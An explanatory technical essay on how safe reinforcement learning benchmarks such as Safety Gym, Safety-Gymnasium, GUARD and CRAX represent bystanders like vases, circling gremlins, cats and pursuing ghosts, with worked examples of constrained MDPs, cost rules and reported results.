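# How reinforcement learning safety environments represent bystanders

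## What counts as a bystander

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward in an environment, usually a simulated one. Environments for safety research often contain bystanders, which play no part in the agent's task but which the agent can damage while doing it. A bystander might be a vase on the floor, an object moving in a circle, a wandering cat, or a simulated person. Researchers count the harm to bystanders to compare training methods. Bystanders differ greatly in how they move and whether they respond to the agent. An agent meets only a few kinds in training, so what it learns may protect only those kinds.

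### A robot crosses a room

Researchers usually write a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

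Suppose a robot has to cross a room to a door four steps away, and a vase stands directly in the way. A state records which square the robot occupies and whether the vase is upright. The robot can step in four directions, and the vase falls if the robot steps onto the vase's square. Each step earns a reward of −1, and reaching the door earns 10.

The policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and the return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Without discounting, the straight path has a return of 6. The path around the vase takes two more steps and has a return of 4, so an agent that learns from reward alone will go through the vase.

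Researchers who want the vase to survive add another signal, the cost, which records unsafe events separately from reward. Here the cost is 1 on the step that topples the vase and 0 on every other step. A constrained Markov decision process is the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

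The symbol π stands for the policy, *r* for reward, *c* for cost and γ for the discount factor, which is 1 in the room. If the limit on expected cost, *d*, is 0, only the detour meets it. If *d* is 0.5, the best policy decides at random at the start, with equal probability, whether to take the detour. It earns 5 on average and breaks the vase in half of its crossings. A limit on expected cost therefore allows some harm, as long as the average stays within the limit. Instantaneous constraints are stricter because they allow no violation at any step, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that agents have more trouble learning under them.

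A designer could instead subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward when the robot breaks the vase. The straight line is then worth 6 − λ and the detour still 4, so the robot breaks the vase every time when λ is below 2 and never when λ is above 2. This threshold is easy to find in such a small room, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in general a designer cannot work out the right penalty before running the algorithm. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behavior, and too severe a penalty may leave the agent unable to learn anything. Their paper introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, and recommends that designers set a limit on unsafe behavior and let the algorithm set the penalty. Many algorithms do this by raising λ while the measured amount of unsafe behavior exceeds the limit,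 *d*, and lowering λ when the amount is below *d*.

### Three conditions

A bystander is anything in the environment that the agent can harm, that the task reward does not depend on, and that does not learn.

Removing a bystander while keeping the robot's actions the same should leave the task reward unchanged. A robot that walks the straight line, for example, earns 6 with or without the vase, so any incentive to spare the vase has to come from something other than the task. Solid objects pass this check only roughly, because a robot that bumps into one may slow down.

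A bystander follows a fixed rule, called the bystander model, and does not learn. The rule may be simply to stand still. A scripted bystander moves in a set pattern or at random and ignores the agent. A reactive bystander responds to what the agent does, for example by stepping aside when the agent comes close, but the way it responds does not change from one episode to the next.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear recent example. In its gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, an AI assistant moves boxes to help a simulated user while a simulated bystander pursues its own goals. The user and the bystander both follow fixed path-planning rules, and they differ only in how the reward treats them. The assistant is trained on a score for the user, and the researchers afterwards measure the bystander's loss of control over its surroundings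 as an externality. Depending on the assistant's powers and objective, the bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts. Yang and colleagues require a bystander to be able to take actions, so they would exclude a vase, which the three conditions count as a bystander.

There are good reasons to require that a bystander follow a fixed rule. Yang and colleagues use one to isolate the effect of the assistant's learning. If the bystander learned too, collisions might fall only because it had become better at getting out of the way. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason: when everyone except the learning agent keeps to a fixed policy, the whole problem remains a Markov decision process.

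Several other things share the screen with bystanders and fail at least one of the conditions.

| | Can the agent harm it? | Does the task reward depend on it? | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated passer-by | Yes | No | No |
| Rigid obstacle | No | No | No |
| Dangerous area | No | No | No |
| Teammate | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Opponent | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

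Obstacles and dangerous areas are the easiest to confuse with bystanders, because they often carry a cost. Safety Gym has "pillars", which are rigid barriers, and "hazards", which are circles on the floor with no physical substance. The robot cannot hurt either, and the cost represents danger to the robot.

Safety Gym can give a separate cost for each kind of element, but Ray and colleagues ran their experiments on a combined signal that is 1 for any kind of unsafe interaction. A low figure on that signal may mean that the agent treated fragile objects gently, or only that it steered well around marked patches of floor.

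### Learning teammates

Researchers who study safety with several agents often discuss concern for others, by which they usually mean teammates. For example, *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a suite of tasks that runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each task has a single robot, such as a four-legged "ant", and several agents that each drive some of its body parts. All the agents learn and receive the same reward. The robot has to avoid crashing into unsafe areas marked in red.

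In the formal model, a constrained Markov game, each agent has its own cost limits, and one agent's action can raise another's later costs by changing their shared state. Gu and colleagues compare this to a car that runs a red light and causes hazards for other traffic further on. The scene contains nobody outside the team, and each agent has a selfish reason to consider its teammates. If the agent controlling the robot's front legs drives them into a wall, it loses reward along with the agent controlling the back legs.

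The same design is still in use. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, also split control of single robots among cooperating agents with a common reward. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trained agents on that suite's velocity tasks, in which they jointly move one robot and incur cost while it exceeds a speed limit. These tasks contain no people, although speeding might endanger people in the real world.

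Shmueli and Shperberg also used battles from the video game StarCraft, with a penalty for each allied unit lost. Here the penalty does represent harm to someone, but only to the learning team's own units. The agents also harm the enemy, which follows a script, but it isn't a bystander because defeating it is the task. The battles also support the worry about severe penalties, because the agents avoided combat and won nothing when casualties weighed five times as much as reward in training.

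### Hard cases

One Safety Gym task places a single vase in the scene, and Ray and colleagues write that "the agent is not penalized for hitting it." The reward does not depend on the vase, and the vase does not learn, so whether it counts as a bystander depends on whether the robot can harm it. In the simulator, the vase is a small movable block that cannot shatter. It is fragile only in the designers' description, and without a penalty for hitting it, nothing in the training signal marks it as something to protect.

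It is best to separate harm, which is what happens to the bystander, from cost, which is a record that the designers may or may not keep. The vase is a bystander for anyone who counts the collisions, even though an agent could hit it in every episode and still have a perfect safety score.

A pursuer, which heads for the agent, is harder to classify. If a catch ends the episode or takes away reward, the pursuer is an opponent, even if it never learns. If contact adds only to the cost, the classification depends on whose injury the cost represents. If it represents injury to the pursuer, the pursuer is a bystander, but one the agent cannot protect by standing still.

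*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes two environments that do not fit the condition on reward neatly. In one, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays operative, and a collision can harm either of them, depending on their positions. A harmed cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot. The reward therefore favors harming the cat, and the agents that gave more weight to their own interests did so more often. Because the cat is dangerous, a robot that keeps its distance may only be protecting itself, so its behavior is poor evidence of how it would treat a harmless cat.

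In their other environment, the robot collects batteries that a person also wants. Each battery the person picks up is one fewer for the robot, so the person fails the check on reward, because the same actions may earn more without them. Yet the person has no role in the task, acts at random, learns nothing and can be left worse off. Excluding them would also exclude a common way of harming people, which is taking what they need. It seems better to count the person as a bystander and note that the incentive is different. Taking a battery is the robot's goal and also harms the person, whereas breaking the vase saves the robot two steps on the way to its goal.

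### The proposals of 2016

The vase example entered the field largely through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). *Concrete Problems* describes a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The paper calls this a negative side effect, where a side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require.

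They also gave a reason to expect such changes to be bad on average. People have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to make things worse than better. And because knocking over furniture is undesirable in most tasks, they thought it worth looking for a general remedy instead of leaving each designer to patch each reward function. They discussed five approaches:

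- **Penalize change.** A penalty on distance from the starting state would give the robot a reason to resist every change, including those made by other agents. They suggested comparing the world with what it would have been under a passive policy. That comparison state is now called the baseline, and it is not easy to choose: a robot carrying a heavy box does something far from passive if it suddenly stops.
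- **Learn the penalty from many tasks.** A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should leave the furniture standing. Training the part that avoids side effects separately from the part that does the task might let designers move it from one robot to another.
- **Penalize influence.** A cleaning robot should perhaps not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics at all. The difficulty is measurement. By the information-theoretic measure they considered, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as one bit of influence, and a crude penalty could even favor smashing a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.
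- **Model the interests of others.** An agent that understood everyone around it could avoid acting against them. Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems of this kind were a long way off.
- **Make the agent uncertain about its reward.** If the agent starts from the assumption that random changes are more likely bad than good, it has a reason to avoid large effects.

The paper that proposed modeling others describes avoiding side effects as a proxy for "avoiding negative externalities" and adds that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." A vase has no interests, so by this reasoning it is something of a stand-in for the people who want it whole. If nobody does, the agent wastes two steps by going around it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built on this remark by adding to the agent's reward an estimate of how well others in the environment would fare after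 it had acted. They counted even processes such as waterways among those others.

Amodei and colleagues also sketched a first experiment in a toy environment with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and a wide variety of obstacles, such as "a bunch of vases". The agent would not be told to avoid the obstacles, which would be randomly rearranged every episode so that the agent could not memorize a safe path. Later experiments would use real environments, and the eventual goal was "successful transfer to totally new applications."

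There is a wide gap between the first and last of those steps. Shuffling the vases tests whether an agent still avoids them in a new layout, but the vases themselves never move. An agent could pass this test and still collide with a moving cat.

### Named harms and unlisted harms

The 2016 paper contains two different problems. If the designer is worried about the vase in advance, a penalty for knocking it over is enough. Amodei and colleagues also considered the other things in the room that the robot might damage, such as an electrical socket it could short out or a wall it could scrape. Nobody can list them all. An agent can learn to avoid a listed harm from the signal that marks it, but avoiding unlisted harms requires a more general tendency, which training on the list is not guaranteed to produce.

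In Safety Gym, the designer names the harms by deciding which elements carry a cost, and the agent receives that cost throughout training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) set out to test whether agents can avoid harms the designer hasn't named, and argued that they need a general heuristic against side effects. In its side-effects environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent learns from an ordinary reward, but the researchers score it with a separate performance function that subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can never get it out.

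Researchers still use this environment. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a version in which pushing the box straight down earns a visible reward of 45 but a true score of 35, while the careful route earns 43 on both. The agent's instructions describe the grid and the moves but do not mention safety or hidden penalties, so the agent has to learn from experience what is dangerous.

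Even here, "unlisted" means unlisted for the agent, since somebody had to think of the corner to subtract 10 points for it. The same is true of *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which graded agents with held-out reward functions, one of which gave 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracted 2 for bumping into a human. Tests like these can show that an agent avoids a harm without instructions, but not how it handles a harm that its evaluators also failed to imagine. The original worry about sockets and walls was partly about such harms.

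Ray and colleagues defend explicit costs partly by arguing that they transfer between tasks. They argue that a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. That is plausible for the cost function, but the policy may not transfer as well, because avoiding a blow also requires some grasp of how people move. A robot trained among slow walkers could have the right cost function and still hit someone running in a new building.

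## Fragile objects and circling objects in Safety Gym

Safety Gym brought the vase from the 2016 proposals into a physics simulator and added a moving bystander, a small block called a gremlin that travels in a circle. The suite consists of a tool for building environments and 27 ready-made ones. Eighteen of these are for safety research, and the other nine contain nothing to avoid, so researchers can check whether a robot can do the task at all. The simulator rearranges the objects at random at the start of every episode.

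### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

Ray and colleagues built three robots. Point slides on a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors and has to coordinate them to steer. Doggo has four legs with three controls per leg, and it must learn to walk before it can move around.

Each robot has three tasks. In Goal, it travels to a marked circle, which moves somewhere new each time the robot arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit up. In Push, it shoves a box into a marked area. Five kinds of element can get in the way:

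| Element | What it is in the simulator | Can it move? | Task where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor with no physical substance | No | All three |
| Pillar | A large rigid cylinder | No | Push |
| Wrong button | A small sphere fixed in place | No | Button |
| Vase | A small, light block | Only if something pushes it | Goal |
| Gremlin | A small, light block | Yes, in a circle | Button |

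Only vases and gremlins could be bystanders. The robot cannot damage a button, and the cost of pressing the wrong one marks a mistake in the task. Counting gremlins as bystanders assumes that the cost of touching one stands for harm to the gremlin. Ray and colleagues describe gremlins only as moving objects that the robot must not touch, and don't specify whether a collision would hurt the gremlin or the robot.

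The 18 safety environments combine the three robots and three tasks with two levels of difficulty, and level 2 has more things to avoid. Three penalize contact with vases (Goal at level 2, once for each robot), and six penalize contact with gremlins (Button at both levels). The other nine penalize only contact with hazards or pillars. No environment contains both vases and gremlins. For researchers with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a shorter list of six, only two of which penalize harm to a bystander.

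Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor, kept all five elements. Ji and colleagues added two robots, a racing car and the four-legged ant, and several tasks in which the cost comes from the robot's own speed or from crossing a boundary. They also made versions of the older tasks for robots that see through a camera. One is set on a construction site, where the robot must operate machines while evading other robots. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully include safety constraints centered on people.

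### Fixed, movable and self-moving objects

The *Objects* page of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation divides everything in the scene into three classes. A "Geom", such as a pillar, stays fixed even when something hits it. A "FreeGeom", such as a vase, stays still until something pushes it. A "Mocap", such as a gremlin, moves by itself in a set pattern.

The box in the Push task is also movable and is physically much like a vase. In the original *engine.py*, both are blocks of the same density, but the box is twice as wide. The robot earns reward for moving the box, while in Goal at level 2 it incurs a cost for moving a vase. An agent can learn to treat the two differently only from this reward and cost.

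A gremlin's circle has a radius of 0.3 meters by default. The program moves a guide around the circle, and the gremlin follows because the simulator ties it to the guide. When laying out the scene, the program keeps the area within 0.5 meters of the circle's center clear of other objects, so the gremlin does not start out bumping into anything.

In the terms used here, a gremlin is a scripted bystander. It does not slow down, turn aside or flee when the robot approaches. The robot can affect its motion only through physical contact, which, according to the documentation, can influence how self-moving objects travel. A vase is simpler still, since it stays in place until something hits it.

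### What a collision costs

The default costs in *engine.py* differ for vases and gremlins. Contact with a vase costs 1 per step. A moving vase adds a cost per step equal to its speed in meters per second, even after the robot has stopped touching it. Contact with a gremlin also costs 1, and the defaults list another cost of 1 for coming within 0.2 meters of it, which would penalize near misses. Vases have no such rule.

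Another setting penalizes how far a vase has moved, but its default is 0, so a vase that the robot has shoved across the room adds no penalty once it comes to rest. In the side-effects environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by contrast, the hidden score depended on where the box ended up, not on how it got there.

Another default setting then turns every cost into 0 or 1, and all the ready-made environments use it. The table shows worked examples for a single step.

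| What happens during the step | Cost before conversion | Cost after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| The robot touches a vase that stays still | 1 | 1 |
| The robot pushes a vase at 0.5 meters per second | 1.5 | 1 |
| A vase slides at 0.5 meters per second after the robot has left | 0.5 | 1 |
| The robot touches a still vase while standing in a hazard | 2 | 1 |

A hard knock can still produce a higher total cost than a gentle one after conversion, but only because the vase slides for longer. The episode's total also cannot be used to count how many vases the robot hit. Pushing one vase for 20 steps gives a total of 20, and so does brushing against 20 vases for one step each if none of them slides afterwards.

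The last row shows a worse problem, which is that hitting a vase adds nothing to the step's total once the robot is inside a hazard. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid vases until it leaves the hazard. Ji and colleagues criticized the conversion on similar grounds, arguing that a vase's speed should affect the cost and that an algorithm loses information when several simultaneous violations look like one.

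The cost-free vase mentioned earlier is in level 1 of Goal, where Safety-Gymnasium's documentation lists eight hazards as the only source of cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page confirms that contact with a vase and the vase's speed both add to the cost.

### What the robot senses

The robot perceives its surroundings through a simulated form of lidar, a sensor that on real robots measures distance with laser light. The simulator divides the space around the robot into equal sectors and gives one reading for each. By the default formula, the reading is

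$$O = e^{-\alpha D}$$

where *D* is the distance to the nearest object in that sector and α, normally 1, sets how fast the reading falls off. An object 2 meters away gives 0.14, one at 1 meter gives 0.37 and one at 10 centimeters gives 0.90. A sector with no object in it gives 0. The sensor thus reports closeness, and the numbers rise as the robot approaches something.

Each kind of object has its own set of readings. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal tasks, the robot gets 16 readings for the goal, 16 for hazards and 16 for vases, along with measurements of its own motion. The vase readings detect only vases. The agent therefore never has to work out what an object is, because the readings for each kind of object are always in the same place in its input.

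The default sensor reads each object's position from the simulator instead of casting rays, so a pillar cannot hide anything behind it. Safety Gym also offers a ray-casting version, but Ji and colleagues found that it failed to detect low-lying objects.

Neither version includes an object's speed or direction of motion. This matters for a gremlin, though not for a vase at rest. The agents in the 2019 experiments used feedforward networks, which choose each action from the current observation alone, so they could tell where a gremlin was but not where it would go next. The far side of the gremlin's circle is 0.6 meters from its present position and could lie in any direction. To be certain of staying off its path, the robot would have to keep at least that far away, plus some room for the width of both bodies.

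### What the 2019 agents learned

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms three times on each of the 18 safety environments. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), two standard methods, learned from reward alone. The Lagrangian version of each adds a penalty for cost and adjusts the size of that penalty during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update.

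Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the three constrained methods had to keep the average cost per episode at or below 25. An agent could therefore touch a gremlin for 25 steps of every episode and still count as safe.

Ray and colleagues divided each result by PPO's result in the same environment before averaging. Return and cost rate are simple ratios, where the cost rate is the average cost per step over the whole of training. The violation measures only cost above the limit:

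$$\text{violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J - 25)}{J_{\text{PPO}} - 25}$$

Here *J* is the agent's average cost per episode at the end of training, and *J*<sub>PPO</sub> is the same average for PPO. The formula applies when *J*<sub>PPO</sub> is above 25. If PPO averaged 125 and another method averaged 45, the other method's violation would be (45 − 25) / (125 − 25), or 0.2.

| Measure | PPO | TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
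|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.0 | 1.094 | 0.784 | 0.24 | 0.331 |
| Violation | 1.0 | 1.132 | 0.593 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Cost rate | 1.0 | 1.004 | 0.646 | 0.245 | 0.265 |

PPO-Lagrangian came close to meeting the limit but earned only about a quarter of PPO's return. CPO kept most of the return, but its excess over the limit was still 59% of PPO's. CPO's result surprised Ray and colleagues because earlier work had found it better than Lagrangian methods at enforcing constraints. They attributed its failure to approximation errors that mattered more in these harder environments.

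An agent can have a low violation without having learned to avoid objects. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation of only 0.021, but its return was 0.0. The robot never learned to get anywhere useful, so this result is weak evidence of how a competent one would behave around vases. TRPO-Lagrangian's results with Point are better evidence of avoidance, because it reached 0.565 of PPO's return with a violation of 0.014. Crowding also reduced PPO-Lagrangian's return, which fell from 0.354 at level 1 to 0.126 at level 2, averaged over all robots and tasks.

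The cost rate matters because agents also do harm while they are learning. Training for Point and Car lasted 10 million steps, so an agent that stayed exactly at the cost limit throughout would still accumulate 250,000 steps of unsafe contact. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods that do not store past experience are bound to have this problem, because they must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them. This harms nobody in simulation, but the same training around real people or pets would be unacceptable.

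### One total for several kinds of harm

All of these figures come from the combined cost signal, which does not show what the agent hit. The combined signal also affects what the agent learns. Because one limit covers every kind of cost, the best policy incurs cost wherever each unit gains the most reward. Suppose that each unit of cost from crossing a hazard saves the robot two steps, while each unit from pushing through a gremlin saves three. The best policy will then avoid hazards and reach the limit by hitting only gremlins. This policy satisfies the constraint, even though gremlins are the only objects in the scene that could be hurt.

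When Ji and colleagues trained the Car robot with PPO in Safety-Gymnasium, its cost in Goal rose from 59 per episode at level 1 to 216 at level 2, while its return barely changed. Level 2 has two more hazards, and it has ten vases that carry a cost, while level 1 has none that do. The vases probably account for much of the increase, but their share can't be calculated from the total cost.

The Button tasks, the only ones with gremlins, were especially difficult. Ji and colleagues tried eight constrained methods with five robots at level 1. No method that kept within the cost limit earned more than about a tenth of PPO's return with any robot. In Goal at the same level, the best method within the limit earned between 29% and 119% of PPO's return, depending on the robot.

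Low returns on the Button tasks do not by themselves show that moving bystanders are much harder to avoid than circles on the floor. The tasks also contain wrong buttons, which Ray and colleagues warn can look like goals to the agent. An agent that becomes too cautious to approach any button would get the same low return as one that cannot get past the gremlins.

Setting a separate limit for each type of harm would solve most of this. A constrained Markov decision process can have any number of cost functions, each with its own limit, so a designer could allow 25 steps in hazards but only one in contact with a gremlin. Researchers could also use Safety Gym's separate cost outputs to report harm to vases and gremlins individually, even for agents trained on the combined signal.

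### Faster simulation, fewer bystanders

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent suite that draws on Safety-Gymnasium but has no bystanders. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and runs its physics simulation on graphics processors, at peak 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods, with ordinary PPO as a reference, and again set the cost limit at 25.

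No method was best in all 24 combinations of task and level. P3O had the highest return within the limit in eight, and FOCOPS in six. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 23 but had the highest return in only two. Its conservative behavior in 2019 was evidently not specific to Safety Gym.

The extra speed also let Tomilin and colleagues measure how much such comparisons depend on chance. With three training runs, the 95% confidence interval for a final score extended on average about 40% of the mean in each direction, which fell to 22% with five runs. Ray and colleagues used three runs per environment, so their averages over all 18 environments are more reliable than their results for any single one.

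Five of the eight tasks in CRAX constrain how the agent moves its own body, for example by limiting its speed, making it crouch or restricting where it may put its feet or arm. The other three, Goal, Push and Circle, take place in an arena with hazards or a boundary. Some hazards are solid obstacles and others are zones the agent can pass through. Tomilin and colleagues describe no fragile objects or moving hazards.

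The goal is the only thing in Push that moves by itself. It stands still at level 1 and travels at a fixed speed of 0.3 at level 2 and 0.6 at level 3, so the agent has to anticipate where to push the block. Because the levels differ mainly in the goal's speed, they are a useful test of how motion affects safety. PPO's cost doubled from 228 at level 1 to 461 at level 3. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit, but its return fell from 26.6 to 5.8. FOCOPS did much better, with a return of 40.8 and a cost just under 25 at level 3, so at least one current method can follow a moving target without exceeding its limit. Avoiding a moving bystander may be a different skill, because the agent earns reward for predicting where the goal will go but might learn to protect a gremlin just by staying far away.

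CRAX improves on how Safety Gym counts costs. In Goal and Push, the costs of several hazards add up, and the cost of some zones grows as the robot goes deeper into them. A similar rule for vases would distinguish a light touch from a violent one.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents on camera images, which don't label each kind of object as the lidar readings do. They tested four methods at level 1. In Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned less reward with images than with lidar, and the constrained methods no longer reliably stayed within the limit. In the other five tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images.

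## Bystanders that wander or pursue

Each gremlin in Safety-Gymnasium moves in a circle, so its position on the circle is enough to predict where it will go next. In other environments, bystanders wander at random, approach the agent or retreat from it, and each of these behaviors requires a different prediction.

### What the agent has to predict

A wanderer, such as the cat in Bussmann and colleagues' environment, ignores the agent. Its exact path is unpredictable, but the agent can learn how far the wanderer is likely to get. If a cat in a corridor steps one square left or right at random, after 16 steps it could be 16 squares from where it began, but its typical (root-mean-square) distance is √16, or 4. An agent that must never touch the cat has to allow for all 16 squares, while one that only has to limit its average number of collisions can plan around a much smaller range and accept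 an occasional collision.

A pursuer's path depends on the agent's, so the agent has to predict how the pursuer will respond to its moves. Waiting, which is often safe around a wanderer, gives a pursuer time to arrive. A faster agent can get away, but it may meet the pursuer again if the task makes it stop or turn back. It could also lure the pursuer to one side before heading for the goal.

A bystander that retreats from the agent prevents many collisions itself. The agent only has to predict whether the bystander can move fast enough and has somewhere to go. In an open room, an agent could drive straight at such a bystander in every episode and never touch it. A low collision count would then be poor evidence that the agent had learned to avoid bystanders, and it might hit the first one it met in a dead end.

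### Moving obstacles in MiniGrid

Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* is a gridworld in the MiniGrid collection. The agent crosses an otherwise empty room to a green square while obstacles move around. It can turn left, turn right or step forward, and it sees a 7×7 area. Rooms range from 5×5 to 16×16. The documentation gives no rule for how the obstacles move, so anyone who wants to know what an agent has learned to predict has to read the code.

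Reaching the goal earns 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the allowed steps the agent has used. Running out of time earns 0, and a collision earns −1 and ends the episode. A successful trip that takes half the allowed steps therefore earns 0.55. Attempting such a trip has a higher expected reward than waiting until time runs out if the chance of a collision is below about 35%.

A collision here seems to represent failure rather than harm to the obstacle. Farama Foundation presents the environment as a test of obstacle avoidance for mobile robots, and the environment doesn't record what happens to an obstacle when the robot hits it. The obstacles also fail the condition on reward, because hitting one lowers the agent's return, so an agent that avoids collisions is only pursuing its own reward. A researcher could turn the obstacles into bystanders by recording each collision as a cost, without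 changing the reward or ending the episode.

### Ghosts in GUARD

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, extended Safety Gym with new robots, tasks and things to avoid. They sort the things to avoid by whether the robot can enter them, whether they move, and whether they occupy the floor or three-dimensional space. For the floor, the first two properties give this arrangement:

| | The robot can enter it | The robot cannot enter it |
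|---|---|---|
| Never moves | Hazard | Pillar, button |
| Moves only when pushed | | Vase |
| Moves by itself | Ghost | Gremlin, ghost |

The paper's overview table says that pillars can be entered and hazards cannot. This contradicts the paper's text, and the labels appear to be swapped. Ghosts appear in both columns because the designer can choose whether they are solid.

This scheme does not record whether an object responds to the robot or whether the robot can hurt it, and both matter for bystanders. It puts gremlins and ghosts in the same class of movement, although a gremlin ignores the robot and a ghost responds to it. Zhao and colleagues describe ghosts as dangerous areas, so ghosts, like hazards, are not bystanders. Ghosts are still useful for testing how much harder avoidance becomes when the thing to avoid approaches.

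The appendix gives their rule of movement:

$$\dot{x} = \begin{cases} v_0\,(o-x) & \text{if } \lVert o-x\rVert > r_0 \\ v_1\,(p-x) & \text{if } \lVert o-x\rVert \le r_0 \text{ and } \lVert p-x\rVert > r_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \lVert o-x\rVert \le r_0 \text{ and } \lVert p-x\rVert \le r_1 \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the ghost's position, $\dot{x}$ its velocity, *p* the robot's position and *o* the center of the arena. The constants *v*<sub>0</sub> and *v*<sub>1</sub> set how fast the ghost moves. A ghost more than *r*<sub>0</sub> from the center moves back toward it. Otherwise the ghost moves toward the robot and stops when it is within *r*<sub>1</sub> of the robot.

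The ghost's speed is proportional to its distance from the robot, so it slows down as it gets closer. If *v*<sub>1</sub> is 0.5 per second, a ghost 2 meters away moves at 1 meter per second and a ghost 1 meter away moves at 0.5 meters per second. When the robot drives away in a straight line at a constant speed *u*, the gap behind it settles at *u*/*v*<sub>1</sub>, if this is more than *r*<sub>1</sub> and the ghost stays inside its area. At 1 meter per second the gap would be 2 meters, and it would be wider at higher speeds.

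The stopping distance, *r*<sub>1</sub>, matters more than the speed. If it is large enough, the ghost stops before contact, and a robot that stands still is safe. An example configuration in the code repository, Intelligent Control Lab's *GUARD*, gives three-dimensional ghosts a size of 0.3 and a "safe_dist" of 1.5, which is probably *r*<sub>1</sub>. Ghosts with these settings would gather around the robot at a distance and block its way out, and contact would usually happen because the robot drove into one. If *r*<sub>1</sub> were 0, they would keep closing in. Zhao and colleagues call ghosts adversarial and write that they always move toward the robot, which fits an *r*<sub>1</sub> of 0 better than 1.5.

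Ghosts may also be easier to predict than gremlins, even though ghosts react to the robot and gremlins ignore it. A single sensor reading does not reveal which way a gremlin is moving, but a ghost's next move inside its area depends only on its position relative to the robot, which the sensors can supply. The networks in GUARD have no memory, but they could still learn this rule.

GUARD also contains objects that retreat, but they are targets, not bystanders. In its Chase task, the robot earns reward for staying close to targets that move away when it comes within *r*<sub>1</sub>. Their speed is again *v*<sub>1</sub> times the distance, so they flee more slowly as the robot gets closer. This makes them possible to catch, but it would be an unrealistic model of a frightened animal. In the Defense task, the targets head for a protected circle unless the robot is close enough to drive them off.

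### Eight hazards against eight ghosts

Zhao and colleagues compared static hazards with ghosts on the Goal task. Each environment had either eight hazards or eight ghosts, with the same rule for cost. They used nine robots: the sliding Point, a jointed swimmer, a four-legged ant, two kinds of two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper, two arms with fixed bases and a drone. The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training for TRPO, which ignores cost, and for its Lagrangian version, which had a cost limit of 0. Each figure is an average of two training runs.

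| Robot | TRPO, hazards | TRPO, ghosts | TRPO-Lagrangian, hazards | TRPO-Lagrangian, ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 7.46 | 6.83 | 2.50 | 2.15 |
| Swimmer | 11.41 | 13.58 | 4.32 | 2.10 |
| Ant | 7.97 | 10.38 | 2.80 | 2.97 |
| Walker | 9.81 | 9.88 | 3.37 | 2.51 |
| Humanoid | 8.23 | 9.97 | 7.68 | 6.68 |
| Hopper | 7.35 | 8.16 | 6.43 | 4.47 |
| Arm3 | 23.86 | 35.75 | 2.14 | 7.51 |
| Arm6 | 15.01 | 49.01 | 6.88 | 8.43 |
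| Drone | 1.68 | 1.73 | 1.05 | 0.92 |

TRPO's cost was higher with ghosts for eight of the nine robots. Zhao and colleagues overstate this as a significant increase for every robot. The cost fell for Point, and the increases of less than 3% for Walker and Drone are too small to mean much with two runs.

Costs rose by far the most for the arms. Arm6's cost more than tripled, perhaps because an arm bolted to the floor cannot move away when ghosts gather around it. But TRPO's return with Arm3 also rose, from 19.9 with hazards to 94.7 with ghosts. Replacing hazards with ghosts should not increase return almost fivefold, so the two settings probably differed for this robot in something besides how hard the obstacles were to avoid.

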